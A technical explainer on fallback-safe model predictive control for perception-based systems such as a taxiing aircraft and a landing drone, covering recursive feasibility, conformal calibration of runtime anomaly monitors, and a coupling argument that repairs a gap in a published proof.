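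The proof shows that if the controller has a valid fallback plan at one step, it also has one at the next. Suppose that it has a valid plan at time t and carries out the first command. At time t + 1, it can drop that command and add the recovery policy at the end, which again makes a plan with n commands. The old tube allowed for every estimate that could come next, so the new estimate lies inside it, and the tube that starts from the new estimate fits, set by set, inside the rest of the old one. The old tube stayed within the limits and ended in the recovery set, so the new one does too, and the recovery policy keeps the state in the recovery set during the added step. A task plan with the same first command also exists, because the task plan may start with any allowed command. The controller always has at least this pair of plans, though it may find a better one. The same reasoning applies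 at every later step until the alarm.

Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*, and the argument for it is standard in MPC. A less familiar argument shows that the tube remains valid after the alarm, even though the perception errors may then be far outside E. The remaining commands don't use the network's estimates, so the errors no longer affect the motion. The aircraft moves as it would if the perception error had dropped to zero at the alarm. Zero lies in E, so the old tube covers this case, and the true state stays inside the tube until it reaches the recovery set.

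The shifting argument also explains why the drone's tube widens so fast. The drone is always within 5 centimetres of its latest estimate, so its position errors don't actually add up. But the controller keeps no record of earlier estimates. At each step it starts a new tube around the latest estimate, which may have jumped, so each tube must be wide enough to contain the next. A controller that used earlier estimates to narrow down the true state could use thinner tubes. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) moves toward such a controller with an observer that supplies updated sets along with its point estimates, and proves recursive feasibility for the resulting controller.

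### How much room a stop takes

A rough calculation shows what the error set costs the taxiing aircraft. Assume that the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. From 5 metres per second, it stops in five seconds and covers 5²/2 = 12.5 metres. Assume also that it brakes without steering and that the estimated heading is straight down the runway. The true heading may be 7 degrees off, so the aircraft may drift sideways by 12.5 × sin 7°, or about 1.5 metres. The distance estimate may be wrong by another 1.3 metres. To stay within 6 metres of the centreline, the aircraft must therefore start braking while its estimated distance is at most

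6 − 1.3 − 1.5 ≈ 3.2 metres.

The shared first command reduces the available room further. The aircraft may drift another 0.6 metres if it rolls on at full speed for one more second before braking, so the controller can allow this only if the estimated distance is at most about 2.6 metres. Beyond that, it has to slow the aircraft or steer it back towards the middle, even though the aircraft is still well inside the runway.

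If the limits on both errors double, to 2.6 metres and 14 degrees, the drift during braking rises to about 3 metres. That leaves only 0.4 metres of room, which is not enough for another second at full speed. The controller could still taxi more slowly, because at half the speed the aircraft stops in a quarter of the distance. The table gives the largest estimated distance from the centreline at which the aircraft can safely start to brake.

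| Largest errors in E | At 5 metres per second | At 2.5 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m and 3.5° | 4.6 m | 5.2 m |
| 1.3 m and 7° | 3.2 m | 4.3 m |
| 2.6 m and 14° | 0.4 m | 2.6 m |

A small error set looks better in this table, but it makes the monitor stop the aircraft more often. With limits of 0.65 metres and 3.5 degrees, an error of 1 metre counts as a perception fault and forces a stop, so the operator loses more trips even though the network is no worse. A large error set makes faults rarer, but the aircraft drives more cautiously on every trip, including the sunny ones. Sinha and colleagues advise choosing a set that at least contains the errors seen in reasonable conditions and then weighing caution against interruptions, but they leave the final choice to the engineer. Even a larger set can't replace the monitor, because no controller can tolerate errors as large as those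 in the rain.

This calculation counts each error once, which matches the physics, whereas the tube in Theorem 1 counts the errors again at every step. For the aircraft, with a distance error of up to 1.3 metres, R₁ reaches 3.9 metres to each side of the estimate and R₂ reaches 6.5 metres. That is wider than the runway, even if the aircraft appears to be on the centreline with a perfect heading, so the exact problem has no solution with this error set. For a solution to exist with the taxiing controller's six one-second commands, the distance error would have to stay below about 0.46 metres, and lower still once the heading error is included. Shorter time steps would make the problem worse, because the tube would widen more often.

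Theorem 1 therefore doesn't strictly cover the taxiing simulations, which must have used some approximation of the exact problem. The braking calculation shows that the idea behind the controller still makes sense for the aircraft, but a proof would need thinner tubes or a more accurate network.

### Solving the problem on board

The controller has to find its two plans within a single time step. This is easiest when the system is linear, meaning that xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ and yₜ = Cxₜ, with matrices A, B and C. Sinha and colleagues then let the fallback plan consist of a planned command plus a correction:

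uₖ = ūₖ + K(yₖ − ȳₖ).

Here ūₖ is the planned command, ȳₖ is the fallback measurement that the plan predicts, and K is a fixed matrix that determines how strongly the controller reacts to the difference. With this rule, the possible deviations of the estimate from the planned path don't depend on the path. They lie in sets that an engineer can compute in advance:

F₀ = {0}

Fₖ₊₁ = (A + BKC)Fₖ ⊕ (A + BKC)E ⊕ W ⊕ E.

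The tube is the planned path with the margin Fₖ ⊕ E around it. The controller can keep the whole tube inside X by shrinking X by this margin and checking at every step that the planned path stays inside the smaller set. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*. Shrinking the limit from 6 metres to 3.2 in the braking example was constraint tightening done by hand. The controller tightens the recovery set and the limits on the commands in the same way.

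If all these sets have flat sides and the cost is quadratic, the problem becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and to the true optimum. Theorem 1 then applies in full, provided that the real system is linear or that W is large enough to cover its difference from the linear model. However, the correction K reacts only to the fallback measurement, so it can steady the drone's tilt and speed but can't bring a drifting drone back to its planned position, which is why the tube keeps widening.

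The aircraft's dynamics aren't linear, since its sideways speed is v sin θ. For nonlinear systems, Sinha and colleagues propose an approximation called *particle MPC*. The controller draws random sequences of errors from E and disturbances from W, simulates the fallback plan under each one, and requires every simulated path to stay within the limits and end in the recovery set. It also tightens the limits by E to allow for the difference between the estimated and true states. An algorithm then improves the plan through a series of convex approximations until it finds a locally optimal plan, which may not be the best overall.

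The proof of Theorem 1 no longer holds when the controller checks plans against only sampled sequences, because a plan that passes them all may still fail under one that wasn't drawn. Recursive feasibility is no longer guaranteed either, since the controller draws new samples at the next time step and the previous plan may fail under one of them. The algorithm may also overlook a valid plan.

The samples can also be milder than reality. If the controller draws the error independently at each step, large errors to the left and right will often follow one another and partly cancel. This is probably why the aircraft's controller found plans even though the exact problem has no solution, since a modest sample hardly ever includes the worst combination of errors. With more samples, the approximation would get closer to the exact problem and eventually have no solution either. Real perception errors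 tend to persist, so a lasting heading error of 7 degrees is quite likely in practice but rare among independent draws. An engineer could add such lasting errors to the samples.

As with the parked aircraft, the controller triggers the fallback whenever it finds no valid pair of plans, a fix that Sinha and colleagues take from earlier work on safe exploration. If the previous fallback plan came from the exact problem and a trusted estimate, it is still safe, so the aircraft stays on the runway but does not complete its trip. The fix therefore preserves the safety part of Theorem 1 even where recursive feasibility fails. It helps less with particle MPC, because it handles a missing plan but not a plan that is unsafe despite passing on every sample.

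### Two simulated camera failures

Sinha and colleagues tested the planner on the simulated drone. They linearised the drone's motion around hovering, which let them use the quadratic program. When the camera failed, the simulator replaced the drone's position estimate with random values between −10 and 10 metres. They used a perfect monitor that compared the estimate with the true state, so missed alarms couldn't affect the outcome.

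In the first simulation, the drone was landing by camera when the camera failed after 1.5 seconds and began reporting random positions. An ordinary tube MPC, which used the same error set E but had no fallback plan, kept steering by those positions and crashed. It was robust only to errors inside E, and the errors after the failure were outside that set. The fallback-safe controller had descended only as far as it could while keeping a plan to climb back to 2 metres without the camera, and it carried out that plan.

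In the second simulation, the drone flew across the road. At every step, the controller solved a separate optimisation problem for the landing area on each side and used the valid solution with the lower objective value, because a single optimisation that also chose between the two areas would have been harder to solve. The drone slowed down before it switched from the near landing area to the far one.

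The comparison controller crash-landed on the road because, by the time it began to look for a landing plan, none could avoid the road. It had the last good estimate to work from at that point, so poor information was not the problem. Its solver used *slack variables*, which let it break a limit for a large penalty instead of returning no answer.

These are single examples with known wind limits and a perfect alarm, so we can't estimate failure rates from them. But the landing shows that the drone needs a fallback, and the crossing shows that the controller must also keep that fallback available before anything goes wrong.

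### Keeping several recoveries open while a language model decides

The 2023 controller keeps one fallback plan ready and carries it out as soon as the alarm is raised. A delivery drone, however, may have several places to land, and the right one may depend on what has gone wrong. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to choose the landing site. Their system, AESOP, must allow for the model's response time, because a drone that flies on for a few seconds may no longer be able to reach the chosen site.

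AESOP combines a fast detector with a slower decision by a language model. The detector uses an embedding model to compare a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful flights. If it finds no similar description, the system queries the language model to choose between continuing the task and going to one of several recovery regions.

The planner computes one task trajectory and a recovery trajectory to each candidate region. All of them share the first action, as in the 2023 design. The recovery trajectories must also be identical to one another for as long as the language model may take to respond. When the detector reports an anomaly, the drone follows this shared stretch, usually descending or slowing down, so every candidate region is still within reach when the response arrives. The drone then heads for the chosen region or, if the model classifies the anomaly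 as harmless, returns to its task.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen region within the planning horizon, as long as the answer arrives in time. But they assume that the drone's state is known exactly and that no disturbances act on it, so AESOP has no error set and no tubes. AESOP protects against dangers in the scene, such as a burning landing site, but not against a wrong position estimate. During normal flight, the planner keeps at least one recovery region within reach, but not necessarily more.

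In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, the drone flew at up to 1.5 metres per second along each axis, and the language model had 1.5 seconds to choose one of four landing zones. In every flight, AESOP reached the zone the model chose. A planner that looked for a path only after the model answered reached it in 15% of flights, and a version of the 2023 controller reached it in 23%.

The 23% is not a fair measure of the 2023 design. The controller in this comparison continued its task until the language model answered, whereas the original design would have started its fallback plan at the alarm. The original design would probably have landed safely in whichever zone it had planned for, but the comparison counted only landings in the zone that the model chose. The result shows the effect of ignoring the language model's delay. AESOP's perfect score follows from its theorem, since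 the simulated flights met the theorem's conditions.

A real quadrotor had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as alternatives. It diverted to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to the holding zone when both were occupied. When it detected an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, it slowed down, waited for the answer and then landed as planned. Computing the trajectories took about 0.02 seconds on the onboard computer, so keeping several recovery options open is practical on a small drone.

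The language model was much slower. The researchers sent 500 queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo over the internet. Answers took 3.1 seconds on average, and 95% arrived within 4.3 seconds, which the researchers chose as the waiting time. The theorem requires every answer to arrive in time, so about one query in twenty could fall outside the guarantee, though none did in the tests. The researchers suggest choosing a fallback automatically when the time runs out, but leave this to future work. The real drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second, but a car at motorway speed would cover about 130 metres in 4.3 seconds.

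Reaching the chosen region does not help if the choice is bad. GPT-4, reasoning step by step about written scenes for an air taxi, called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Both models are now old, and a newer one may well choose better, but the theorem would still not guarantee a good choice.

The anomaly detector is also a weak point. In simulated driving scenes, the best text-based version was about 94% accurate when given a correct list of the objects in view, but only about 70% accurate when given the output of a real object detector. The researchers attribute the drop to the artificial look of the simulated images, but a system of this kind has to work in settings that look unfamiliar. The alarm threshold was set from the scores of normal scenes, so it gave no bound on missed anomalies.

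Later systems, such as FORTRESS (Ganai and colleagues) and *AutoAgent0* (2026), choose a recovery more flexibly but no longer keep a recovery plan available in advance. *AutoAgent0*, which is built for cars, leaves a trained driving model unchanged and checks each path the model proposes against fixed rules covering, for example, collisions and drivable space. If no path passes, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as braking, going around an obstacle or reversing, and adjusts it until it passes the same check.

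On Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark of rare road situations, *AutoAgent0* improved all three driving models it was tried with and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. Part of the gain may come from better perception, because the researchers trained extra modules to detect pedestrians and obstacles. The system looks for a recovery only after it has rejected the driving model's proposals, so it can't ensure that a recovery exists. In some runs it found none, and the car avoided a collision but remained stopped.

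## The runtime monitor and the calibration of its alarm

The fallback plan protects the aircraft only if the alarm sounds no later than the first perception fault. The runtime monitor has to detect faults from the anomaly score alone, because computing the perception error would require the true state, which the aircraft relies on the perception network to estimate.

Sinha and colleagues accept any score computed from the sensor data received so far, and they make no assumption about how closely it follows the perception error. If engineers set the threshold correctly, the probability of a missed fault stays bounded even when the score is useless, although a useless score would stop almost every trip.

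### What an anomaly score can measure

Because the perception network has to stay as it is, the score must come from a component that engineers add around it. Some networks learn to reject inputs they can't handle, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that changing such a built-in monitor requires retraining the whole model.

The taxiing aircraft uses the *reconstruction error* of an autoencoder, as Richter and Roy's robot did. The autoencoder reduces each camera image to 64 numbers before rebuilding it, and Sinha and colleagues trained it on images from the same clear mornings as the perception network. This score doesn't involve the perception network, so it is easy to add but may not track that network's errors. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder may accurately rebuild an image that the perception network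 misreads, or poorly rebuild one with an unfamiliar building that doesn't affect the position estimate.

*Distance in feature space* depends on the perception network as well as the image. Engineers record the values in one of the network's hidden layers for every training image, then measure how far a new image's values lie from them. Many use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The best layer and distance measure vary by dataset, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for choosing them.

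*Ensemble disagreement* requires several networks trained for the same task. If five networks all place the aircraft 20 to 40 centimetres left of the centreline, the estimate is probably good, but if their estimates range over 8 metres, at least some are badly wrong. A variant, Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network and runs it several times with different units switched off at random. Both methods need several passes for each image, which a small onboard computer may not complete in time. Networks trained on images from the same clear mornings may also make the same mistake in the rain, and the ensemble would then show little disagreement. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, judge both methods insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but acceptable for testing and for less critical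 systems.

*Consistency checks* compare the network's output with other information, such as the distances measured by a laser scanner. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) combined many such checks for Apollo Auto, Baidu's driving software. One of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain which checks failed. In realistic simulated driving scenarios, their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and typically ran in under five milliseconds. The monitors don't need access to the inner workings of the perception modules, so they would work with an unchanged network.

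The taxiing aircraft has little to check its camera-based estimates against. It could use the speed reading to check whether successive estimates are physically possible, because an aircraft rolling almost straight ahead at 5 metres per second can't move 3 metres sideways in one second. But this check would miss an error that grew slowly, and it wouldn't detect a 7-metre error once the estimate had settled there.

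None of these scores is reliable without calibration. Ferreira and colleagues report that published experiments conflict and don't support firm conclusions about which detectors work. Several methods that did well in their original papers did poorly when some of the same researchers tested them. In a comparison cited by Hodge and colleagues, none of five scores did best across all datasets and models. They add that detectors still perform poorly on inputs only slightly different from the training data, and that detectors sensitive enough to pick up subtle changes in content can fail under slight image noise. Sinha and colleagues cite a proof that, in a number of settings, no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs with the usual statistical guarantees.

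### One score from each run

To set the threshold, the operator needs examples of real faults with their anomaly scores. Suppose rain spoils the estimate for the last 40 seconds of a calibration run. With one time step per second, this gives 40 faulty estimates, each with a score. But the scores will be similar because they come from the same rain on the same runway, so they may provide little more information than one observation. Treating them as 40 independent observations would make the operator far too confident in the threshold.

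The same problem arises in operation, because the monitor makes a decision at every time step and its decisions within one run are correlated. Conformal methods usually give a guarantee for one prediction at a time, and Sinha and colleagues found no existing method that covered a whole run of correlated decisions.

The calibration uses at most one score from each run. A fault occurs when the perception error leaves the error set. The stopping time of a run is the step at which its first fault occurs, or the end of the run if there is no fault. If the run has a fault, the score at the stopping time is its fault score, and the operator ignores all later scores. Runs without a fault contribute no fault score. Because the runs are independent draws from the same deployment context, the fault scores are also independent.

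One score per run is enough because the controller only needs an alarm at or before the first fault. A monitor that would sound at the first fault meets this need, even if it also sounds earlier.

Early alarms complicate the argument slightly because they change the rest of the run. Once the aircraft starts to brake, its camera records different views from those it would have recorded otherwise. The argument therefore compares the real run with a hypothetical one in which the controller ignores every alarm until the first fault. If the monitor misses the fault in the real run, it has been silent up to that point, so the two runs are identical until then. The probability of a miss is therefore no higher than the probability that the monitor is silent at the first fault of the hypothetical run. The operator can record such a run during calibration by leaving the monitor off and letting the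 instruments that measure the true state trigger the fallback at the first fault.

The first fault is also the right moment to sample the anomaly score. In the taxiing simulations, bad weather built up over five seconds, so the estimate could leave the error set while the rain was still fairly light and the score only moderately high. Using scores from the heavy rain a few seconds later would give a higher threshold, and the alarm might then sound too late.

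### Ranking a new score among past faults

The calibration rule comes from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, who designed it for single warnings, such as telling a driver that another car is about to come too close. Sinha and colleagues apply it to fault scores. It has four steps:

1. The operator carries out the calibration runs and records the true state, the estimate and the anomaly score at every time step.
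2. From each run with a fault, the operator keeps the fault score. This gives M scores, a₁ to a_M.
3. In operation, the monitor computes the current score a at every time step and counts how many of the M fault scores are higher. Adding one to this count gives the rank r of the new score, where rank 1 is the highest.
4. The monitor raises the alarm if r/(M + 1) ≤ 1 − δ.

The monitor sounds the alarm unless the new score would be unusually low for a fault, and it does not test whether the score is high for clear weather.

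The rule amounts to a fixed threshold. Let K be the largest whole number not greater than (1 − δ)(M + 1). The monitor sounds the alarm whenever a is above the fault score in position M + 1 − K, counting up from the lowest. The operator can calculate this threshold before the first trip, and the aircraft needs to store only that number.

If the new score equals some of the fault scores, the rule breaks the tie at random. This rarely matters for a reconstruction error, but matters a great deal for a score with only two values, such as a consistency check that gives 1 for "inconsistent" and 0 for "consistent". Suppose the check gave 1 at 18 of 19 past faults and 0 at the other. With δ = 0.05, the monitor would then sound the alarm at random on half of the steps where the check found nothing wrong, so the aircraft would hardly ever finish a trip. A score that varies gradually makes it much easier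 for the monitor to distinguish faults from normal driving.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if every order of the list is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes what can come next. If the weather grew steadily worse from the first calibration run to the first commercial trip, the scores would not be exchangeable, because the commercial trip's score would be more likely than the others to be the highest.

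Suppose now that a fault occurs in a new run, that a is the score at that moment, and that no two scores are equal. If the M old scores and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the highest, the second highest and so on down to the lowest. Its rank r therefore takes each value from 1 to M + 1 with probability 1/(M + 1). The monitor sounds the alarm for the K values of r that satisfy r ≤ (1 − δ)(M + 1), so

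Prob(miss) ≤ 1 − K/(M + 1).

Rounding down to a whole number lowers a quantity by less than one, which means that K > (1 − δ)(M + 1) − 1. Substituting this gives

Prob(miss) < δ + 1/(M + 1).

Luo and colleagues give this bound. Their proof uses only the ranks, so the bound holds for any score, perception network or distribution of errors. Sinha and colleagues add a term for cases where new runs differ from the calibration runs.

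The proof also doesn't depend on how often faults occur, because the rule ranks the new score only among faults. An operator could schedule calibration runs for bad weather to collect faults faster, as long as the kinds of fault appear in the same proportions as in normal service. Luo and colleagues varied the fault frequency in driving data by deleting safe examples from the calibration set, and the results stayed much the same.

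### An example with 19 fault scores

Suppose that 100 calibration runs produce M = 19 faults, the lowest fault score is 0.31, and the operator chooses δ = 0.05. Then (1 − δ)(M + 1) = 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the alarm sounds for ranks 1 to 19 and stays silent for rank 20. A score has rank 20 when it is lower than all 19 fault scores, so the alarm sounds at any score above 0.31.

The monitor misses the next fault only if that fault's score is the lowest of the 20, which has a probability of exactly 1/20, or 5%. The general bound is twice as high, at 0.05 + 1/20 = 10%.

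The bound is loose here because 0.95 × 20 is a whole number, so no rounding is needed. With one more fault score, 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, which rounds down to 19. The threshold moves up to the second-lowest score, and the monitor misses a fault with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, just under the bound of 9.8%. The extra score nearly doubles the miss rate, but the higher threshold also causes fewer false alarms.

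An operator who needs a miss rate of at most 5% and relies on the general bound must subtract 1/(M + 1) from the target before choosing δ. With 19 scores, this leaves δ = 0, and the monitor sounds the alarm at every step. The direct calculation shows that 19 scores are just enough to meet the 5% target.

The 5% miss rate is an average over everything left to chance, including which 19 faults occurred during calibration. If all 19 happened to have high scores, the threshold is too high and the true miss rate is above 5%. How far the true rate may be from 5% depends on M.

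It is also an average over all kinds of fault, so, as with the rare foggy trips, the monitor could miss every fault of one rare kind and still meet the 5% limit. Luo and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee that holds separately for particular conditions, such as rain and dry weather, and note that a method for providing one would have to work with little data to be useful in robotics.

### What a poor score costs

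False alarms have no comparable bound, because the rule doesn't use scores from runs without faults. If fault scores start at 0.31 and the score in clear weather never exceeds 0.10, there will be no false alarms. If a low sun regularly pushes the score to 0.40, the aircraft will stop on most sunny evenings, even though the miss rate is the same as in the first case.

Long runs make false alarms more likely, since a single high score is enough to stop the aircraft. A detector that rarely errs on single images may therefore still stop the aircraft needlessly too often on a runway. The operator can estimate how often this will happen by counting how many of the fault-free calibration runs would have set off the alarm.

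Luo and colleagues also prove that too little data makes false alarms unavoidable. Suppose that a warning rule uses only the rank of the new score among T past faults and misses at most a share ε of faults, whatever the distribution of the scores. Then its false alarm rate is at least

1 − (1 + T)ε.

With nine past faults, for example, the new score has ten possible ranks. A rule that stays silent for even one of these ranks misses one fault in ten. To reduce this to one in twenty, the rule has to ignore the score half the time and sound the alarm anyway. It then gives a false alarm in at least half of harmless situations, which matches the formula's result of 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the limit on misses were 1%, the false alarm rate would be at least 90%.

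With 19 past faults and a limit of 5%, the formula gives zero, so a shortage of data no longer makes any false alarms unavoidable. Luo and colleagues suspect the result holds for every rule that needs no assumptions about the distribution, but they prove it only for rules based on ranks.

More data can't fix a bad score, however. If the scores have the same distribution at faults as in harmless situations, the alarm will sound equally often in both. A monitor that catches 95% of faults, for example, will also sound the alarm in 95% of harmless situations.

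### Tests on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on recorded traffic from two public datasets: nuScenes, which has 952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, and a Lyft dataset, which has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. An existing program, Trajectron++, predicted how the vehicles around a car would move. A situation counted as unsafe if another vehicle actually came too close. The distance measure treated a gap straight ahead as shorter than an equal gap to the side. The predicted distance served as the score, so a low score meant danger.

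The calibration sets contained only 50 to 70 unsafe situations for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The average miss rate over 100 random splits of the data always stayed within the bound and came within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was very good, at well below 1%, but it counts only one decision per 20-second scene, and a warning system in a car would make many decisions in that time.

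The second test involved a robot gripper. A network called GQ-CNN uses an object's shape to predict the probability that a particular grasp will succeed, and the system should warn of grasps that will fail. With ε = 0.05, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of good grasps. With ε = 0.10, it missed 10% of failures, and false alarms fell to 4%.

The researchers then made the score worse by mixing in random noise. When noise made up a quarter of the score, the miss rate stayed within the bound but false alarms increased, and they increased again when noise made up half. When the researchers replaced the score entirely with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within the bound, but the monitor raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps, as expected from the argument about useless scores.

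These tests don't show whether misses tend to occur together. The guarantee covers each fault separately, so a fleet of cars could have no misses for months and then many on one foggy morning. A single driver may not care, since most drivers have few dangerous moments, but the company that runs the fleet would. Luo and colleagues measured how much the miss rate varied between the 100 divisions of the Lyft data. With ε = 0.06, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. They find this reassuring, and chance would produce roughly this much variation with about 50 unsafe situations if misses were independent. But they took only one vehicle's path from each scene, so the test couldn't show whether misses cluster within a scene or on a foggy morning.

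### Recent calibrated monitors

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour is partly unknown, and they need to know when to break off. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for one such manoeuvre, in which the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way for a second and then fully the other way. They simulated the manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft parameters until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached the limit of 0.5 g.

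Like Sinha and colleagues, they kept a single observation from each unsafe run, but took it a quarter of a second before the limit was reached. The taxiing monitor doesn't need this lead time, because its controller always has a fallback plan ready. A quarter of a second gives a pilot very little time to notice the warning and react.

The monitor predicts the aircraft's motion a quarter of a second ahead from its last three measurements. It computes a score by taking the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest unsafe example and subtracting the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score indicates danger. To calibrate the threshold, the method computes the same score for each of the 50 unsafe examples, leaving that example out of the comparison, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set. The pilot sees a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the risk, and the alarm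 sounds when this number reaches the chosen miss rate.

Feldman and colleagues also round up, which is more cautious and removes the extra 1/(M + 1) from the bound. With 20 fault scores and a limit of 5%, for instance, they round 21 × 0.95 = 19.95 to 20 instead of 19. The threshold is then the lowest score rather than the second lowest, and the miss rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. The taxiing monitor could use the same rounding.

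The researchers repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested each resulting monitor on 500 new runs. The average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Removing the prediction step, or replacing it with a standard data compression method, led to more false alarms. Only one alternative gave fewer false alarms than the original monitor. It used the predicted sideways acceleration as the score, but its miss rate slightly exceeded the chosen limit, which the researchers attributed to averaging over only ten sets. When engineers can write down the safety limit, a simple score built on it may still be better than a general-purpose one.

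All of these runs came from a simplified linear model of the aircraft. The guarantee would hold for a real test flight only if the aircraft behaved like a random draw from the simulated ones. That assumption is hard to justify for an aircraft that pilots are testing because its behaviour is uncertain.

Sometimes a score fails because the camera can't see the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied robots that use a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. In one task, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice and had to avoid spilling any. They ran 50 trials with a full bottle. With only a camera, the world model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. When the robot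 also had a touch sensor on its finger, which could help it feel whether the bottle was full, the model gave a spill-causing movement such a low probability only once.

An alarm set at 20% would therefore have missed most of the spills in the camera-only version. Conformal calibration can correct this by lowering the threshold until the alarm catches enough spills. But a full bottle and an empty one look the same from outside, so the robot would also stop many harmless movements with an empty bottle. Kim and colleagues found that calibration made the robot safer and also more cautious.

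Their other task shows how an engineer might notice such a problem before calibration. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A safety controller that used only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. Yet a simple classifier could detect overheated wax with 87% accuracy from the ordinary camera's images, against 97% for infrared, which makes the ordinary camera look adequate.

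The wax was usually not overheated, which accounted for much of that 87%, because a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". Kim and colleagues therefore estimated *mutual information*, which measures how much an image reduces the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot. On a scale where 1 means the image removes all uncertainty, the ordinary camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80.

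## The guarantee for the whole system and its test on a taxiing aircraft

The controller keeps the aircraft on the runway as long as the alarm sounds no later than the first perception fault, and conformal calibration bounds how often the alarm comes too late. Theorem 2 of Sinha and colleagues combines these results into a bound on the probability that a run breaks a limit.

### From a missed fault to a broken limit

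Let p be the probability that a run has a perception fault, and let m be the miss rate. By Theorem 1, a run can break a limit only if it has a fault and the monitor misses it, so

Prob(a run breaks a limit) ≤ p × m.

Sinha and colleagues then replace p with 1, the largest value it can have, and m with its calibrated bound:

Prob(a run stays within its limits) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(M + 1) − Δ.

Here δ is the monitor's setting, M is the number of fault scores, and Δ is a penalty for differences between the calibration runs and later trips. By Corollary 1, Δ is zero if the operator calibrates in the same deployment context, with the same controller, and uses the instruments that record the true state to trigger the fallback at the first fault.

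The calibration runs are also safe, however badly the network performs, because the instruments catch every fault immediately. This matters on a real runway, where the operator needs perception faults for the calibration but doesn't want the aircraft to veer onto the grass.

### What has to be true

The guarantee depends on all of these conditions:

- At the start, the controller has a valid pair of plans, the estimate lies inside the error set, and the monitor raises no alarm.
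- The model of the aircraft's motion is correct, and disturbances such as wind stay within their assumed limits at every step.
- The fallback measurement is exact at every step.
- The recovery policy keeps the aircraft in the recovery set.
- The controller checks its fallback plan against every possible error and disturbance, not just a sample of them.
- The calibration runs and later trips are independent draws from the same deployment context.
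- During calibration, the operator has the true state at every step and uses the same network, anomaly score and controller as in service.

The starting conditions are the easiest to meet, because someone can check the aircraft's position before it moves. If the alarm sounds at the first step, the aircraft can stay parked.

The conditions on wind, motion and the fallback measurement must always hold. If any of them fails, the risk increases as it would with a faulty wheel encoder, and the monitor does not protect against it. For example, an aircraft could slide off an icy runway without triggering an alarm, even with a perfect position estimate.

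### A mistaken step in the proof

The proof of Theorem 2 relies on a lemma about the miss rate, and the lemma's proof has a gap. To miss a fault, the monitor must be silent at every step before the fault and also at the fault itself. Sinha and colleagues therefore write the miss rate as a product:

Prob(silent at the fault, given no earlier alarm) × Prob(no earlier alarm).

Both probabilities apply to runs with a fault. The proof drops the probability of no earlier alarm, since it is at most 1, and bounds the other by δ + 1/(M + 1). But the calibrated bound applies to all faults, including those that an alarm would have preceded. Corollary 1 assumes that faults without an earlier alarm have the same distribution of scores as faults in general, although they are likely to be harder to detect.

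Suppose that 100 runs have a fault and that in 10 of them the monitor's threshold is above the fault score, so the alarm doesn't sound at the fault. In 60 of the other runs, the rain builds up slowly and the alarm sounds before the fault. In the remaining 30, it sounds exactly at the fault. The 10 runs with no alarm at the fault are 10% of all the runs, but 25% of the 40 runs without an earlier alarm. The proof would need the 25% to be at most 10%.

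The final result is still correct in this example because only 40% of the runs reach the fault without an earlier alarm, and 25% of 40% is 10%. The 40% factor, which the proof drops, exactly offsets the higher miss rate among the harder faults.

Limiting the comparison to runs without an earlier alarm also affects the calibration data. The monitor is less likely to raise an alarm if the calibration happened to produce a high threshold, so among these runs the new scores are no longer independent of the calibration scores. The conformal argument requires a new score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, which is no longer guaranteed.

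### Playing the same run twice

Comparing the deployed system with a run in which the controller ignores every alarm until the first fault avoids both problems. To make the comparison exact, both runs share the same outcomes for everything that depends on chance, such as the weather, the gusts, the camera noise and the planner's random numbers. In the deployed run, the monitor is in charge, while in the supervised run, the instruments trigger the fallback at the first fault.

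The two versions are identical until the first alarm or fault. So if the monitor misses a fault in the deployed version, the supervised version has the same fault at the same step, with the same score, and that score must be too low to set off the alarm.

Every missed fault in service therefore corresponds to a low fault score in a supervised run. Such a run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which the operator also carried out under supervision, and the conformal bound applies to it directly:

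Prob(a run breaks a limit) ≤ p × (δ + 1/(M + 1)),

where p is now the probability that a supervised run has a fault. Probability theorists call this a *coupling* argument, because it links two random processes by giving them the same random draws.

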